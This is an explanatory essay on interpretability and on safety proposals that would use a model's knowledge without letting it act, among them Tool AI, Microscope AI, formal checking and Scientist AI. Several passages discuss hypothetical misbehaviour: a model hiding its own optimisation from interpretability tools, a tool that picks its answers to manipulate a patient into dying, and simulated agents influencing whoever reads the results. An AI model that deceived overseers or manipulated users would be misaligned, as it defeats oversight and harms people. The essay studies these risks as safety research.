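# Reading the meaning of unfamiliar structures inside neural networks

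## What is inside a trained network, and what reading it would mean

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A trained network stores what it has learned as numbers that nobody wrote. One open question in the field is whether people can work out what those numbers mean, especially where they represent concepts that no human has. This matters in practice because some proposals for safe AI depend on people extracting knowledge from a model instead of letting the model act on it. Answering the question requires some idea of what the numbers are and what would count as having read them.

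### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through many steps of simple arithmetic. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a number, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. This function is often the ReLU, which turns a negative sum into zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. A layer is a set of neurons that take the same inputs, and its outputs are the inputs of the next layer. Training sets the multipliers, called weights, which stay fixed when the network runs. The numbers the network computes between its input and output are called activations, and they change with the input.

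A language model takes in text, cut into words and word-fragments (tokens), and outputs a probability for each token that might come next. Training lowers the model's average surprise at human writing, as Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians. The surprise at a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. A program adjusts all the weights slightly to lower this number, and repeats the step over an enormous quantity of text. The number depends only on the model's outputs, so it doesn't reward a weight or an activation for representing something a person could name. Developers design only the training process and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

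Most language models are transformers, whose layers share a store called the residual stream. For each token, the stream is a list of numbers, often thousands long. Each layer's components compute outputs from this list and add them to it. The tutorial *mechanistic interpretability part 4* (2025) compares this running sum to a shared communication bus.

There is no reason to expect the 500th number in the stream to always stand for the same nameable thing. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a short argument for this. If we scramble a list of activations with any reversible linear transformation M, and build the inverse of M into the weights that come next, the new network behaves exactly like the old one, although the numbers in the list are different. A single position is therefore no more likely to have a meaning than any random mixture of positions.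 In practice, some positions in real residual streams do stand out, which Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* provisionally attributes to Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training. The argument doesn't apply to neurons inside a layer, because the ReLU acts on each of them separately and so gives each a distinct role, but many neurons still respond to several unrelated things.

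A researcher with the weights can measure every activation exactly, repeat any experiment and change any number, so secrecy is not what makes a network hard to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this researcher to a physicist who can see and move every particle but still cannot explain the weather.

### Features as directions

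Combinations of positions may carry a fixed meaning even if single positions do not. A feature is a property of the input that a network tracks, such as "this text is in French". In Elhage and colleagues' account, the network stores each feature as a direction in the space of its activations. Suppose there are only two activations and French has the direction w = (0.6, 0.8). A text that is French to degree 5 then produces the activations (3, 4), which is five times w. The dot product with w, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results, recovers the 5: 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. If the text is also formal to degree 2, and formality is stored along (−0.8, 0.6), at right angles to w, the activations become (1.4, 5.2), but the dot product with w is still 5. You can't tell how French or formal the text is from either 1.4 or 5.2 alone.

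One reason to expect networks to store features this way is that a neuron also computes a dot product before its ReLU, so the next layer can pick out such a feature in a single step.

The definition of a feature deliberately includes properties that people don't understand. Elhage and colleagues considered limiting features to properties that people find interpretable, but saw a problem with this. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist yet recognises, and it would be odd to deny that this structure was a feature.

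### Superposition: three features in two dimensions

A plane has room for two directions at right angles, and a space of n dimensions has room for n. Networks can nevertheless store more features than that by letting the directions overlap, which is what researchers call superposition. The smallest interesting case puts three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) illustrates such a triangle with rock, paper and scissors, so let a network read reports of that game and store

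rock = (1, 0), paper = (−½, √3/2), scissors = (−½, −√3/2).

Each direction has length one, and the dot product of any two is −½. This dot product is the interference between two features. When one feature is active, the readout of each other feature shifts by −½ times the active feature's strength. The table shows what happens when each active feature has strength 1.

| Mentioned in the text | Activations | Dot products (rock, paper, scissors) | After a ReLU |
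|---|---|---|---|
| rock | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| rock and paper | (½, √3/2) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| none | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature active, the ReLU removes the negative interference and the readout is exact. With two active, each reduces the other to half strength, and if one is less than half as strong as the other, it disappears from the readout. With all three active, the directions cancel, and the activations are the same as for a text that mentions none of them. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that no decoder could then tell the two texts apart.

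No other layout of three unit directions in a plane has less total overlap than the triangle. For d unit directions in m dimensions, the sum of the squared dot products over all ordered pairs of different directions is at least d(d − m)/m. For three directions in a plane, this lower bound is 3/2, which the triangle reaches because each of its six ordered pairs contributes 1/4.

Whether a network benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions depends on how often the features occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were nearly always active, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in two opposed pairs. At 90 per cent it stored all five, as a pentagon.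 Larger spaces have room for far more features, since the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the dimension. How much large trained networks rely on superposition is disputed, but the triangle shows why their neurons can be hard to interpret. Its first activation rises for rock and falls for both paper and scissors, so it doesn't stand for any single thing.

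### Probes, interventions and sparse autoencoders

A probe tests for a property that the researcher chooses in advance. The researcher runs many labelled inputs through the network, such as texts marked as French or not French, and fits a linear formula that predicts the label from the activations. A good score on fresh inputs shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Shi and colleagues note that a linear formula can already recover many properties from a network with random weights. A bad score is also inconclusive. For example, if a network stores two features as opposites in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂, every linear readout leaves at least half of the variation in each feature unexplained, while a readout with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly as long as they are rarely active.

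An intervention directly changes only some of a network's activations while it runs. The researcher can delete a direction (ablation), copy in activations that another input produced (patching) or add a multiple of a direction (steering), and then look at the output to test whether the network uses the information. In 2023 Gurnee and colleagues (reviewed by Shi and colleagues) located single neurons that detect French text. Removing one such neuron raised the prediction error by 8 per cent in a model with 70 million weights but by only 0.2 per cent in a model with 6.9 billion, so the larger model hardly depended on its detector.

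Probes and targeted interventions both need a candidate to start from, and a sparse autoencoder can supply candidates. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned list of directions. Given activations h, it computes a strength for every entry, z = σ(Uh + b), where σ is a function like the ReLU, and then rebuilds the activations as ĥ = Dz + c, where the columns of D are the directions in the list. Training adjusts U, D, b and c to make ĥ close to h while keeping most of the strengths at zero. The triangle shows why this can work. If texts mention one throw at a time, their activations fall on three rays from the origin, and a list with one direction per ray rebuilds every point from a single entry, which recovers the three features without anyone having named them.

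The method still requires the researcher to choose the length of the list, and it assumes that features are straight directions and seldom active. The rebuilt activations also lose some of the original information. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers in 2024 replaced activations in GPT-4 with the output of a sparse autoencoder that had 16 million entries, the model's performance fell to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

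### Four things that people call reading

**Predicting outputs.** A person can learn to predict a network's outputs without looking inside it. This ability can be tested on new inputs, preferably unlike those the person learned from. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an account that gets the outputs right "behaviourally faithful".

To label a part of a network is to claim that a neuron or direction "is about" something, such as French or sentiment. A fair test is whether someone given only the label can predict when the part will be active on new inputs. The test also needs a control, because people find patterns easily. In 2021 Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators sets of sentences that most strongly activated either the language model BERT's own coordinates or random directions. Annotators saw a common pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for coordinates and 82 per cent of those for random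 directions, compared with 14 per cent for sentences picked at random. Labels written by language models need the same control. Even a label that passes may fit only loosely. In 2017 OpenAI researchers named a neuron the "sentiment neuron" because it tracked the tone of film reviews fairly well. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes a new name for the neuron's concept, to remind people that it probably differs from human sentiment in systematic ways.

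**Giving a faithful account of the computation.** An account is faithful in this stronger sense when its intermediate steps match those of the network. An account can predict the outputs correctly and still get the steps wrong. For example, one small transformer learned to add numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, as the hours do on a clock. It used a method based on the Fourier transform, which represents numbers as waves, and researchers recognised the method only in retrospect. Someone who made the natural assumption that the network adds the numbers and subtracts the limit when the total is too large would predict its answers correctly but be wrong about how it computes them. Telling such accounts apart requires changing the network's activations. A faithful account predicts the effects of changes that nobody used in constructing it, and should even predict the mistakes they cause.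 If a direction represents French, patching it into the activations of an English text should lead the network to treat that text as French.

**Coming to possess the concept.** The test of this change in a person is whether they can apply the concept to new cases with the model switched off. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) used a test of this form with AlphaZero, a program that reached a superhuman level at chess by playing against itself. Four leading grandmasters studied positions that exemplified concepts from the program, and all four then scored better than before. Four players is a small sample, but the design measures whether people can use the concepts themselves. The grandmasters did not need an account of the network's arithmetic, so a person can gain a concept without a faithful description of how the machine computes it. A faithful description can also fail to teach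 the concept, as a complete list of the network's weights would.

The word "reading" is best kept for assigning content to an internal structure in a way that predicts what the structure does in new cases. A label becomes a reading once its predictions hold up under interventions. Possessing a machine's concept takes more than this, and having a new word for the concept is not enough, because, as Hewitt and colleagues stress, people can refer to a concept before they understand it.

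### Unfamiliar format and unfamiliar concept

A structure inside a network may look foreign because it represents a familiar concept in a form no person would have chosen. Examples include the Fourier method for clock addition and the days of the week, which several language models arrange around a circle in a plane of their activations. A researcher can label the inputs, fit a probe and patch the circle to see whether answers about weekdays change. Once the layout is clear, the researcher has no further concept to learn, since the days of the week are already familiar.

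Or the concept itself may be new to people. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of the 37th move by the Go program AlphaGo in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which startled expert players. They suppose that the move relied on a general pattern on the board that people still had not understood nine years later. This is unconfirmed, because a program that searches ahead can also find a strong move without using a general concept. Ayonrinde and Jaburi divide the machine concepts that people lack into those that people could learn with effort and good explanations, and those that have no workable translation into human terms. "Alien content" means content that humans do not or cannot express in their own concepts, so it covers both kinds.

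One objection is that there are no unfamiliar concepts, because ordinary language can describe anything given enough words. Hewitt and colleagues grant that such a description may always be possible, but reply that it may be too long to think with, as if one had to explain what a house is every time one wanted to say "houseboat". On this view, a concept is more unfamiliar the more a person would have to learn before they could use it.

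The difference matters because the tools don't work equally well in both cases. A probe needs labelled examples, and nobody can label examples of a concept that nobody has. A sparse autoencoder can return a direction for such a concept, but a person or a language model must then describe it in existing words, and the nearest word may fit well enough to hide the mismatch. Signs of a mismatch would be that the label's errors follow a pattern and that interventions have effects the label doesn't predict. A familiar concept stored in an unfamiliar format produces the same signs. Shi and colleagues report that when researchers applied sparse autoencoders to the way Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, represents years, most of the resulting lists of directions broke the years into pieces, some responding to a decade and others to a final digit. Someone who saw only one of those pieces could easily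 mistake it for a concept with no human name. Failure to read a structure is therefore weak evidence that it represents an unfamiliar concept, at least until someone has ruled out a familiar concept in an unfamiliar format.

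## Proposals that would use a model's knowledge without letting it act

Many worries about advanced AI concern agents, systems that choose actions to bring about effects in the world. Some researchers have therefore proposed that people use a system's knowledge by consulting or studying it, and then act themselves. Every plan of this sort requires people to read an answer and the reasons for it, a list of stated hypotheses, or the network itself. How much trouble alien content causes depends on which of these they have to read.

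### Tool AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of an organisation that worked on the risks of advanced AI. One of his objections was that the institute neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps. In the passage that *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces, he grants that it plans routes far better than he does, but denies that it has a "utility" to maximise. It displays a route, and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky imagined a general system that would work the same way. It would predict the outcome of each possible action, score the outcomes against the user's request, and report the best action without carrying it out, along with its expected consequences.

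Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied that producing such a report is much harder than it sounds. A chess program can recommend a pawn move, but its full reason for the move is a tree of billions of move sequences. A more advanced tool might recommend a DNA sequence whose protein cures a cancer, but no human could check unaided that the protein folds as predicted, so users would have to take the answer on faith. The designers could make understandability part of the score, but the program would then be choosing reports for their effect on a human mind. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease and the program reports that death is near and unavoidable. The patient despairs and dies, which eliminates the disease at no cost and makes the prediction correct.

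Karnofsky's best defence is to score a program's answers without counting the user's reaction. A route planner, for example, ranks routes by driving time, regardless of whether drivers find its maps persuasive. This removes the incentive to persuade users, but it doesn't help them check an answer they can't understand. If they can check it by other means, as with a proof that a computer can verify, they don't need to read anything else. Otherwise, they need to know the program's real grounds for the answer, and an explanation it produces separately may not reflect those grounds.

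A tool can also become an agent. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues point out in *The Scientist AI* that a language model that only predicts text has no goals as a predictor, but that developers can easily give it some through the software around it or through further training with rewards.

### Microscope AI

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher then at OpenAI, suggested studying what a network has learned and ignoring its answers altogether. Evan Hubinger reported the idea in 2019 in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, warning that the account was his own interpretation of Olah. Researchers would train a network to predict some body of data, never deploy it, and study its internals for knowledge they could use in their own decisions. In Olah's example, Google Translate gives its users translations, whereas a network used this way, as a microscope, would give them the knowledge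 of languages implicit in the program. The plan rests on his view that nobody can understand a model without also understanding the data it works on.

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) set out four criteria and used them to judge the proposals, including Microscope AI.

**Outer alignment** is the question of whether people would like a model that perfectly pursued its training objective. Here the objective is prediction, and Hubinger suspects that perfect prediction would not be safe. He relies on Paul Christiano's argument about the universal prior, an idealised predictor that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. Some short programs describe worlds with agents in them, and those agents might have reasons to manipulate whoever uses the predictions. But no computer can calculate the universal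 prior, and Hubinger allows that practical approximations could be fine.

**Inner alignment** is the question of whether training produces a model that pursues the objective. Most plans accept that the model may do some optimisation of its own, meaning a search for whatever best achieves a goal, and try to ensure that the goal is good. Microscope AI would allow no such optimisation, and researchers would check for it with interpretability tools and halt if they found any. Hubinger sees two difficulties. A world-model that can identify the best action for a given agent in a given situation probably has to search through actions to do so, which makes modelling hard to separate from optimising. The tools would also have to detect optimisation before the model became deceptive enough to hide it.

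A method is **training-competitive** if a developer with a reasonable lead could adopt it without losing that lead. In 2020, training predictors seemed affordable to Hubinger, given the success of GPT-2, an early language model, but he could not say how expensive it would be to extract what they had learned.

**Performance competitiveness** is the ability to do the jobs that people want advanced AI for. Hubinger calls this perhaps the biggest question mark over the plan. Better human understanding won't control a robot's fingers or help with vast numbers of small decisions for which hiring a person costs too much. It could be enough where a few decisions deserve a lot of thought, as in running a company or directing research. People might also use it to learn how to build other safe systems for the remaining jobs.

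Both questions of competitiveness depend on how much knowledge people can extract. A microscope is only as useful as what people learn from it, unlike a translation program, which is useful even to someone who knows nothing about how it works. Suppose a network has learned a thousand regularities in some data, and scientists already know 900 of them. If their tools reveal those 900 and ten more, the scientists have recovered 91 per cent of the network's knowledge but learned only ten new regularities.

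The knowledge that people can't read from a model may also be the knowledge they most want. Olah expected networks to become easier to read as they improved, because weak networks use confused concepts. In his experience, InceptionV1, an image classifier, was easier to interpret than the older and less accurate AlexNet. He guessed that this trend would continue until about human level, and that beyond it the concepts would stay crisp but become "quite alien". The evidence for the first half of this prediction was limited, and the second half was conjecture. If he is right, a microscope gives the clearest view of things that people already know. Hubinger suggests that a human overseer with AI assistance could continue to understand models for longer as they improve, but people would then also have to trust the assistants' reports.

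Olah thought microscopes were unlikely to compete with agents, and he put more hope in using interpretability to find faults before deployment. But he thought a group of developers with a strong lead might be able to rely on microscopes for some time.

### The size objection and formal checking

Another objection to Microscope AI is that no one will ever fully understand a useful network. Anyone who could reproduce everything the network does from their own understanding would not need it. The part they have not understood could contain something important, such as a hidden optimiser.

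Olah offers a partial answer. He hopes that researchers can translate a network into computer code that people can understand. The code might be as long as the Linux operating system kernel, but it would be faithful to the network. Few people could keep all of it in mind, but a team could divide the reading and consult any part when needed. This works only if the parts make sense separately. People must also be able to learn the code's basic terms, and they may not be able to if the network's content is alien.

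David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, proposes to check a network without understanding it. He would use a model-checker, a program that tries to prove that a system has some formally stated property, on the whole network, including the parts no one can interpret. People would need to understand only the property and a small program that verifies the proof.

A tiny network shows what this involves. Let it take two numbers a and b between 0 and 1 and compute

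y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a).

The property to prove is that y never exceeds 1. A crude checker bounds each ReLU separately by 1, so it can only prove that y is at most 2. A better one splits the problem into cases. When a is at least b, the second ReLU gives zero and y = a − b, which is at most 1. When b is larger, y = b − a, which is also at most 1. The proof doesn't use the fact that the network computes the distance between two numbers. But each ReLU can be on or off, so n of them can give up to 2ⁿ cases. With 300 neurons, that is more cases than there are atoms in the observable universe. Practical checkers therefore need shortcuts, and Dalrymple hypothesises that they can be good enough for the networks that matter.

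Model-checking answers the size objection when the worry is safety and someone can state the property precisely. It is easy to state that "y is at most 1", but "this plan will not injure anyone" requires a formal description of injury and of the world in which the plan unfolds. The proof holds only as far as that description is right, so people must be able to read the description even if they never read the network. Model-checking also can't replace a microscope, because a proof doesn't extract the network's knowledge. Someone who learns that y is at most 1 still doesn't know what the network computes.

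To extract knowledge from a model, Dalrymple suggests that people keep only the part of its learned world-model that they can fully understand, and act on that. He thinks this is likely to work for models of the world but not for policies, which are rules for choosing actions, because even in a world as simple as the game of Go, the best policy can be far beyond human understanding. The plan depends on the knowledge people need for their most important problems fitting into human concepts. If a cure depended on a regularity that no human could grasp, this method would discard that regularity.

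### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who leads the nonprofit LawZero as scientific director, wants a system that states its knowledge in ordinary language from the start. In 2025, he and twelve co-authors proposed Scientist AI as an alternative to general-purpose agents, which leading companies increasingly focus on building, according to the abstract on LawZero's *Research* page. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) gave the first full safety argument for the system's central component, a predictor that estimates how likely a statement is to be true.

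A model that learns to continue human text also learns to imitate the goals and errors of the people who wrote it. LawZero would therefore rewrite most sources in the training data as records of who claimed what. "The Sun revolves around the Earth" is false, but it is true that Ptolemy wrote it, and the predictor has to explain why he did. The possible explanations must always include that the claim is true. The predictor should then learn to distinguish what people would say from what is true.

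A second component, the Explainer, proposes statements that bear on a question, and the predictor assigns probabilities to them. Suppose the question is whether a bridge cable will fail this year and the Explainer proposes "the cable has corroded". If the predictor gives corrosion a probability of 0.2, failure with corrosion 0.5 and failure without it 0.01, the answer is

0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.108.

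An engineer can dispute any of the three inputs. Training would also penalise the predictor for inconsistency, such as giving these numbers but putting the overall risk at 0.01.

People using Scientist AI would read sentences and probabilities, which is far easier than reading weights. But a neural network still produces each probability, and the predictor can also answer directly without an Explainer. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network could contain beliefs that no statement expresses. They consider eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it internally believes, only partly solved. Scientist AI could therefore use unfamiliar content to reach a probability while giving its readers only the part that can be put into words.

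Their case for safety is meant to hold despite this. Training must be "consequence-invariant": it may correct the predictor for being wrong but never reward it for the consequences of its answers. They illustrate the corresponding property of a predictor with a marker that moves left or right along a line, in a world where moderate forecasts are self-fulfilling. Let b(z) be the amount by which the forecast at position z favours moving right. Because left and right are otherwise alike, a consequence-invariant predictor must satisfy b(−z) = −b(z). Such a predictor cannot steer the marker to position 5 from every starting point, because that would require pushing right at both 3 and −3. It can still steer the marker to 0, because pushing left at 3 and right at −3 satisfies the rule. The property therefore rules out some hidden goals but not all.

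The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor anyway. A guardrail withholds any answer that the predictor itself estimates would raise the risk of a specified harm too much. A predictor counts as dangerous if its use behind this guardrail still raises that risk beyond a set limit. The proof groups predictors into bands by how far they are from the ideal one. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let C be the largest factor by which training can increase the share within a band. Then at every stage of training

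probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

The share in every band is at most C × R, so the average over all the bands is too. If R were one in a billion and C a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million.

Everything then depends on whether C and R are small. To suggest how small R might be, Bengio and colleagues consider a mental-health chatbot that does serious harm only if the guardrail misjudges 100 crucial turns with each of 100 users. If each of these 10,000 errors had an independent chance of one in a hundred, the chance of all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But the errors could easily share a cause. If a tendency to underrate slow psychological harm produced all 10,000, R could be about as large as the chance of that tendency. In their appendix, they similarly warn that dangerous predictors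 can be far less rare if harmful errors lie along common directions of variation. No one can calculate C or R directly, and a search for dangerous predictors can disprove a claim that R is small but cannot confirm it. Being able to read the network would add evidence the theorem doesn't provide, because a probe or an intervention might find a tendency to underrate one kind of harm.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) makes clear that the argument also leaves out deliberate misuse and honest mistakes. Much of the system remains to be built. The July paper lists requirements for the step that rewrites the data but gives no finished algorithm. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that it would use computing resources donated by NVIDIA to train and evaluate core components at scale.

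### Whether knowledge separates from agency

All these plans assume that a system can know a great deal without being an agent. Fornasiere and colleagues divide agency into three components, each a matter of degree: the range of actions a system can take, its preference for some outcomes over others, and its intelligence. They hope to maximise intelligence while limiting the other two. Their example of prediction without preference is the laws of physics, since gravity applies in the same way to a planet and a falling apple.

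Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an alignment researcher, doubts that understanding can exist on its own in this way. In 2022 he argued that an idea has meaning only through its place in a mind. A computer simulation of a coffee cup contains information about the cup, but without further work it is not connected to any ability to pick the cup up, describe it or tell it from a bowl. An idea also has to be extended to unforeseen situations, and it takes an agent to investigate and extend it. He concludes that new understanding always comes with agency.

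Even if he is right, the agency need not belong to the machine. He acknowledges that when someone has a new idea and works it into their thinking, the agency involved is largely their own. Under Microscope AI, the scientists would connect and extend the ideas. His argument still implies a limit on speed. If a model produces understanding faster than people can absorb it, either the surplus goes unused or some other agent uses it. This is close to Hubinger's doubt about performance, though the reasoning is different.

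He also argues that anyone who uses an idea without understanding it can't be sure that it gives neutral answers. They could check by rediscovering the idea, as someone might rederive the laws of electric circuits from experiments, but this takes a lot of work and may leave some of the idea's free choices unchecked. A microscope that gave people working rules without the concepts behind them would leave them with the same problem.

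Benson-Tilsen's argument about search is more worrying. When people can't solve a problem, they can run a program that looks for a solution. The harder the problem, the more new understanding the search must find. He argues that a program that has found a lot of new understanding can probably keep finding more, and that something that can do so almost without limit is a mind with agency.

The argument is weakest where it moves from what a search found to what the resulting system can do. When researchers train a network like AlphaFold, the training procedure does the searching. The trained network can apply what the search found and need not be able to look for more. The argument is much stronger for a system that must do new science while it runs, because that system has to choose which questions to pursue. Scientist AI is partly such a system, since its Explainer looks for useful hypotheses.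 Fornasiere and colleagues accept that the Explainer may produce misleading or self-serving arguments, and they rely on the neutral predictor to reject them. Their plan therefore includes some of the agency that Benson-Tilsen expects and tries to control it.

Another objection is that an accurate world-model must include models of agents, because much of what happens in the world results from people and organisations pursuing goals. To predict a good strategist, the model may have to work out good strategies, and that planning ability could then come to influence its outputs. Some critics also suggest that agents inside a detailed enough simulation might guess that they are simulated and try to influence whoever reads the results.

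Hubinger describes a plan called STEM AI, which would leave agents out of the data by training a model only on science, engineering and mathematics. People would use interpretability tools to check that the model wasn't reasoning about anything else. They would have to recognise what its reasoning was about, which is easier than learning everything it knew. But even scientific data carries traces of agents, because people choose which experiments to run and record. The restriction would also prevent the model from helping to align AI with humans, since that requires reasoning about them.

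In the discussion of standalone world-models such as those Thane Ruthenis proposes, another reply is that a model can represent agents without simulating them in detail. A program can compute sin(x) without summing the infinite series x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − …, and a world-model can likewise predict that a shopkeeper will raise prices without reproducing the shopkeeper's thoughts. This works where behaviour is regular, but predicting a clever opponent's original plan may take at least as much computation as devising it.

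The best answer is that some planning will take place inside the model, but what matters is what that planning controls. A chess commentator can work out White's best move without playing White. Bengio and colleagues draw the same distinction between predicting an agent and being one. The distinction disappears when the answer to a question is the modelled agent's plan. Fornasiere and colleagues give the example of asking what an expert chemist would do in the user's position to make LSD. They would bar the public from asking any questions about the behaviour of agents.

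Even with such a ban, a modelled agent could influence the answer to an innocent question. To test for this, researchers could change the goal that the network attributes to a modelled person and see which answers change. Predictions about that person and anything the person affects should change. If the estimated strength of a bridge cable that the person never touches also changes, the modelled goal is influencing more than it should. To run this test, researchers must first find where the network represents the goal and recognise it as a goal.

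## Thought experiments and philosophical arguments about unfamiliar content

Researchers who look for a goal inside a network already have the concept of a goal. Benson-Tilsen also considers a harder case, in which investigators can inspect a machine closely but lack the concepts they need to understand it. His thought experiment suggests that they might learn more by leaving the machine alone for a while.

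### The alien computer

Explorers in the ruins of an alien civilisation find a working computer. Its memory is a large array of cells, each electrically charged or uncharged, and the explorers can watch the charges change in complicated but orderly ways. The program uses a data structure, a way of arranging information in memory, that humans could understand but that is unlike any they have thought of. The explorers have no other alien computers to compare with this one. How should they try to find out what the structure is?

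Benson-Tilsen discusses this in a dialogue between Red and Blue. Blue suggests the methods of ordinary science. The explorers could look for correlations between memory cells, or between the cells and the current on the wires going in and out. They could also simulate various algorithms and see which ones produce similar patterns. Red replies that with all these methods, the explorers would keep an idea only if it soon improved their predictions of the memory. A half-formed version of the right concept may not do that, so they would probably discard it. Red illustrates the difficulty by replacing the alien structure with a hash table, which programmers know well, and imagining an investigator called Green who has never heard of one.

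A hash table lets a program find an item without searching the whole collection, because the program calculates the item's place from the item itself. Take a table with seven slots, numbered 0 to 6, and number the letters of the alphabet from A = 1 to Z = 26. The place of a name depends on its first and last letters and on a fixed number s, called the seed:

slot = remainder when (s × first letter + last letter) is divided by 7.

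If that slot is full, the name goes into the next free one, and slot 0 follows slot 6. With a seed of 3, Ann goes into slot 3, because 3 × 1 + 14 = 17, which leaves a remainder of 3. Ben and Eve both give 20, which leaves 6, so Ben takes slot 6 and Eve moves on to slot 0. Leo goes into slot 2. With a seed of 5, Ben and Eve no longer collide, but Ann and Leo do.

| Slot | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
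|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 3 | Eve | empty | Leo | Ann | empty | empty | Ben |
| Seed 5 | empty | empty | Eve | Ben | empty | Ann | Leo |

To look up Eve with seed 3, the program calculates 6, finds Ben there and then finds Eve in the next slot. To look up Tom, it calculates 3, finds Ann, then reaches an empty slot and stops, because it would have found Tom by then if the name were in the table. As long as the table has enough free slots, a lookup takes only a few steps on average, however many names it holds.

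Green sees only the charges. The same four names have produced two patterns, and between them no name keeps its slot and different names collide. Real hash functions scramble their inputs far more thoroughly than this one. Some programming languages, such as Python, change the seed between runs, and the table may also be in a different part of memory each time. Someone who knew about hash tables could still recognise one, for example by spotting when the program moves everything into a larger table, but Green doesn't know to look for that.

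### Three lessons about understanding

Benson-Tilsen's first lesson is that the level at which people collect data matters more than how complete the data is. An operating system divides memory, processor time and access to devices among programs. A record of every memory cell captures the system's full state, but it is much easier to learn how the system works from code that mentions those tasks. Similarly, someone could simulate the physics of a pocket calculator and predict every digit on its screen without using the concept of addition to explain them. Michael Faraday had an easier job with electromagnetism because his magnets and wires let him explore its structure fairly directly.

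People can also learn a concept by working on the problem it solves. Red gives Blue a hint: in the year 3000 humans will call the alien structure a "J-tree", although nobody will ever have deciphered the computer. Blue works out that humans must have invented J-trees independently, presumably because they are useful in programming. The explorers should therefore program a computer to do something demanding, such as helping to run a large business. Green could get a more specific task, although it would give away much of the answer. For example, Green could try to apply a slow calculation to a long list full of duplicates without repeating any work. Anyone who tries this will want a quick way to check whether an item has come up before, which a hash table provides.

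Blue notices a loophole, since Green could run an automated search for a program that does the job and end up with a working hash table without understanding it. People who train neural networks are in much the same position.

The last lesson is about what counts as understanding. People who understand hash tables can build one without consulting the memory records, adapt the idea to another purpose, and recognise a hash table that works differently from the first. They can also explain the idea in a few paragraphs so that someone else can make predictions with it. These tests are similar to the one the chess grandmasters took with AlphaZero's concepts, and passing them requires more than producing a reading.

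The advice to work on the same problem as the machine assumes that different solvers tend to arrive at the same concepts. The natural abstraction hypothesis is the general form of this idea. The small transformer that learned clock addition is a reason for some caution. People had long done that kind of arithmetic, but researchers could recognise the network's method only because mathematicians had developed Fourier analysis for other purposes. The example therefore supports developing a broad range of concepts more than working on the machine's task.

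If Benson-Tilsen is right, Microscope AI would save less work than it seems to, because people would have to do much of the learning away from the network. They could still use the network to find out that there is a regularity worth looking for and to check their ideas about it.

### How far a network resembles the alien computer

Green can only watch the memory, whereas a researcher can also choose a network's inputs and intervene in it. If Green could do the same, it could quickly make progress on the small table above. Suppose Green fixes the seed at 3 and stores one name at a time in an empty table. Changing the first letter from A to B, or from B to C, moves the name three slots along. Each step in the last letter moves it by one slot. Green could work out the formula from a few dozen trials.

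Green would learn more by intervening. If Green erases Ben from slot 6 in the table of four names, the program can no longer find Eve either, because it reaches an empty slot before it gets to her. This suggests that a search continues past full slots and stops at empty ones. Green could also count how many cells the program reads for each lookup and notice that the number hardly rises as the list grows. Green would still have to work out why anyone would arrange the table this way, but the experiments point fairly directly to the answer.

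Benson-Tilsen also considers a version closer to interpretability research, in which the investigator can read all of the memory and the processor. He still thinks it would be very hard to arrive at the core ideas of an operating system. But this investigator can read everything without necessarily being able to change it. Networks are also easier to interpret than hash tables in one way, because their activations tend to preserve more of the relations between inputs. A good hash function scatters similar items, whereas a network that treated similar inputs in unrelated ways would do badly on new ones. On the other hand, a hash table contains one main idea, while a large network may contain many that depend on each other. Even a known machine can be hard to decipher from measurements, as neuroscientists found when they tried their own methods on a microprocessor.

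*We have in fact reverse engineered alien datastructures*, a reply to Benson-Tilsen, describes physics as an alien computer that people have largely deciphered. The basic concepts of physics turned out to be nothing like what earlier generations expected, and people mostly reached them by adjusting imperfect theories to fit new measurements. For example, between 1900 and 1925, physicists developed a theory of which orbits electrons could occupy. Everyone admitted it made no sense, but it roughly worked. Werner Heisenberg's matrix version of quantum mechanics then explained many of the same results in a more unified way.

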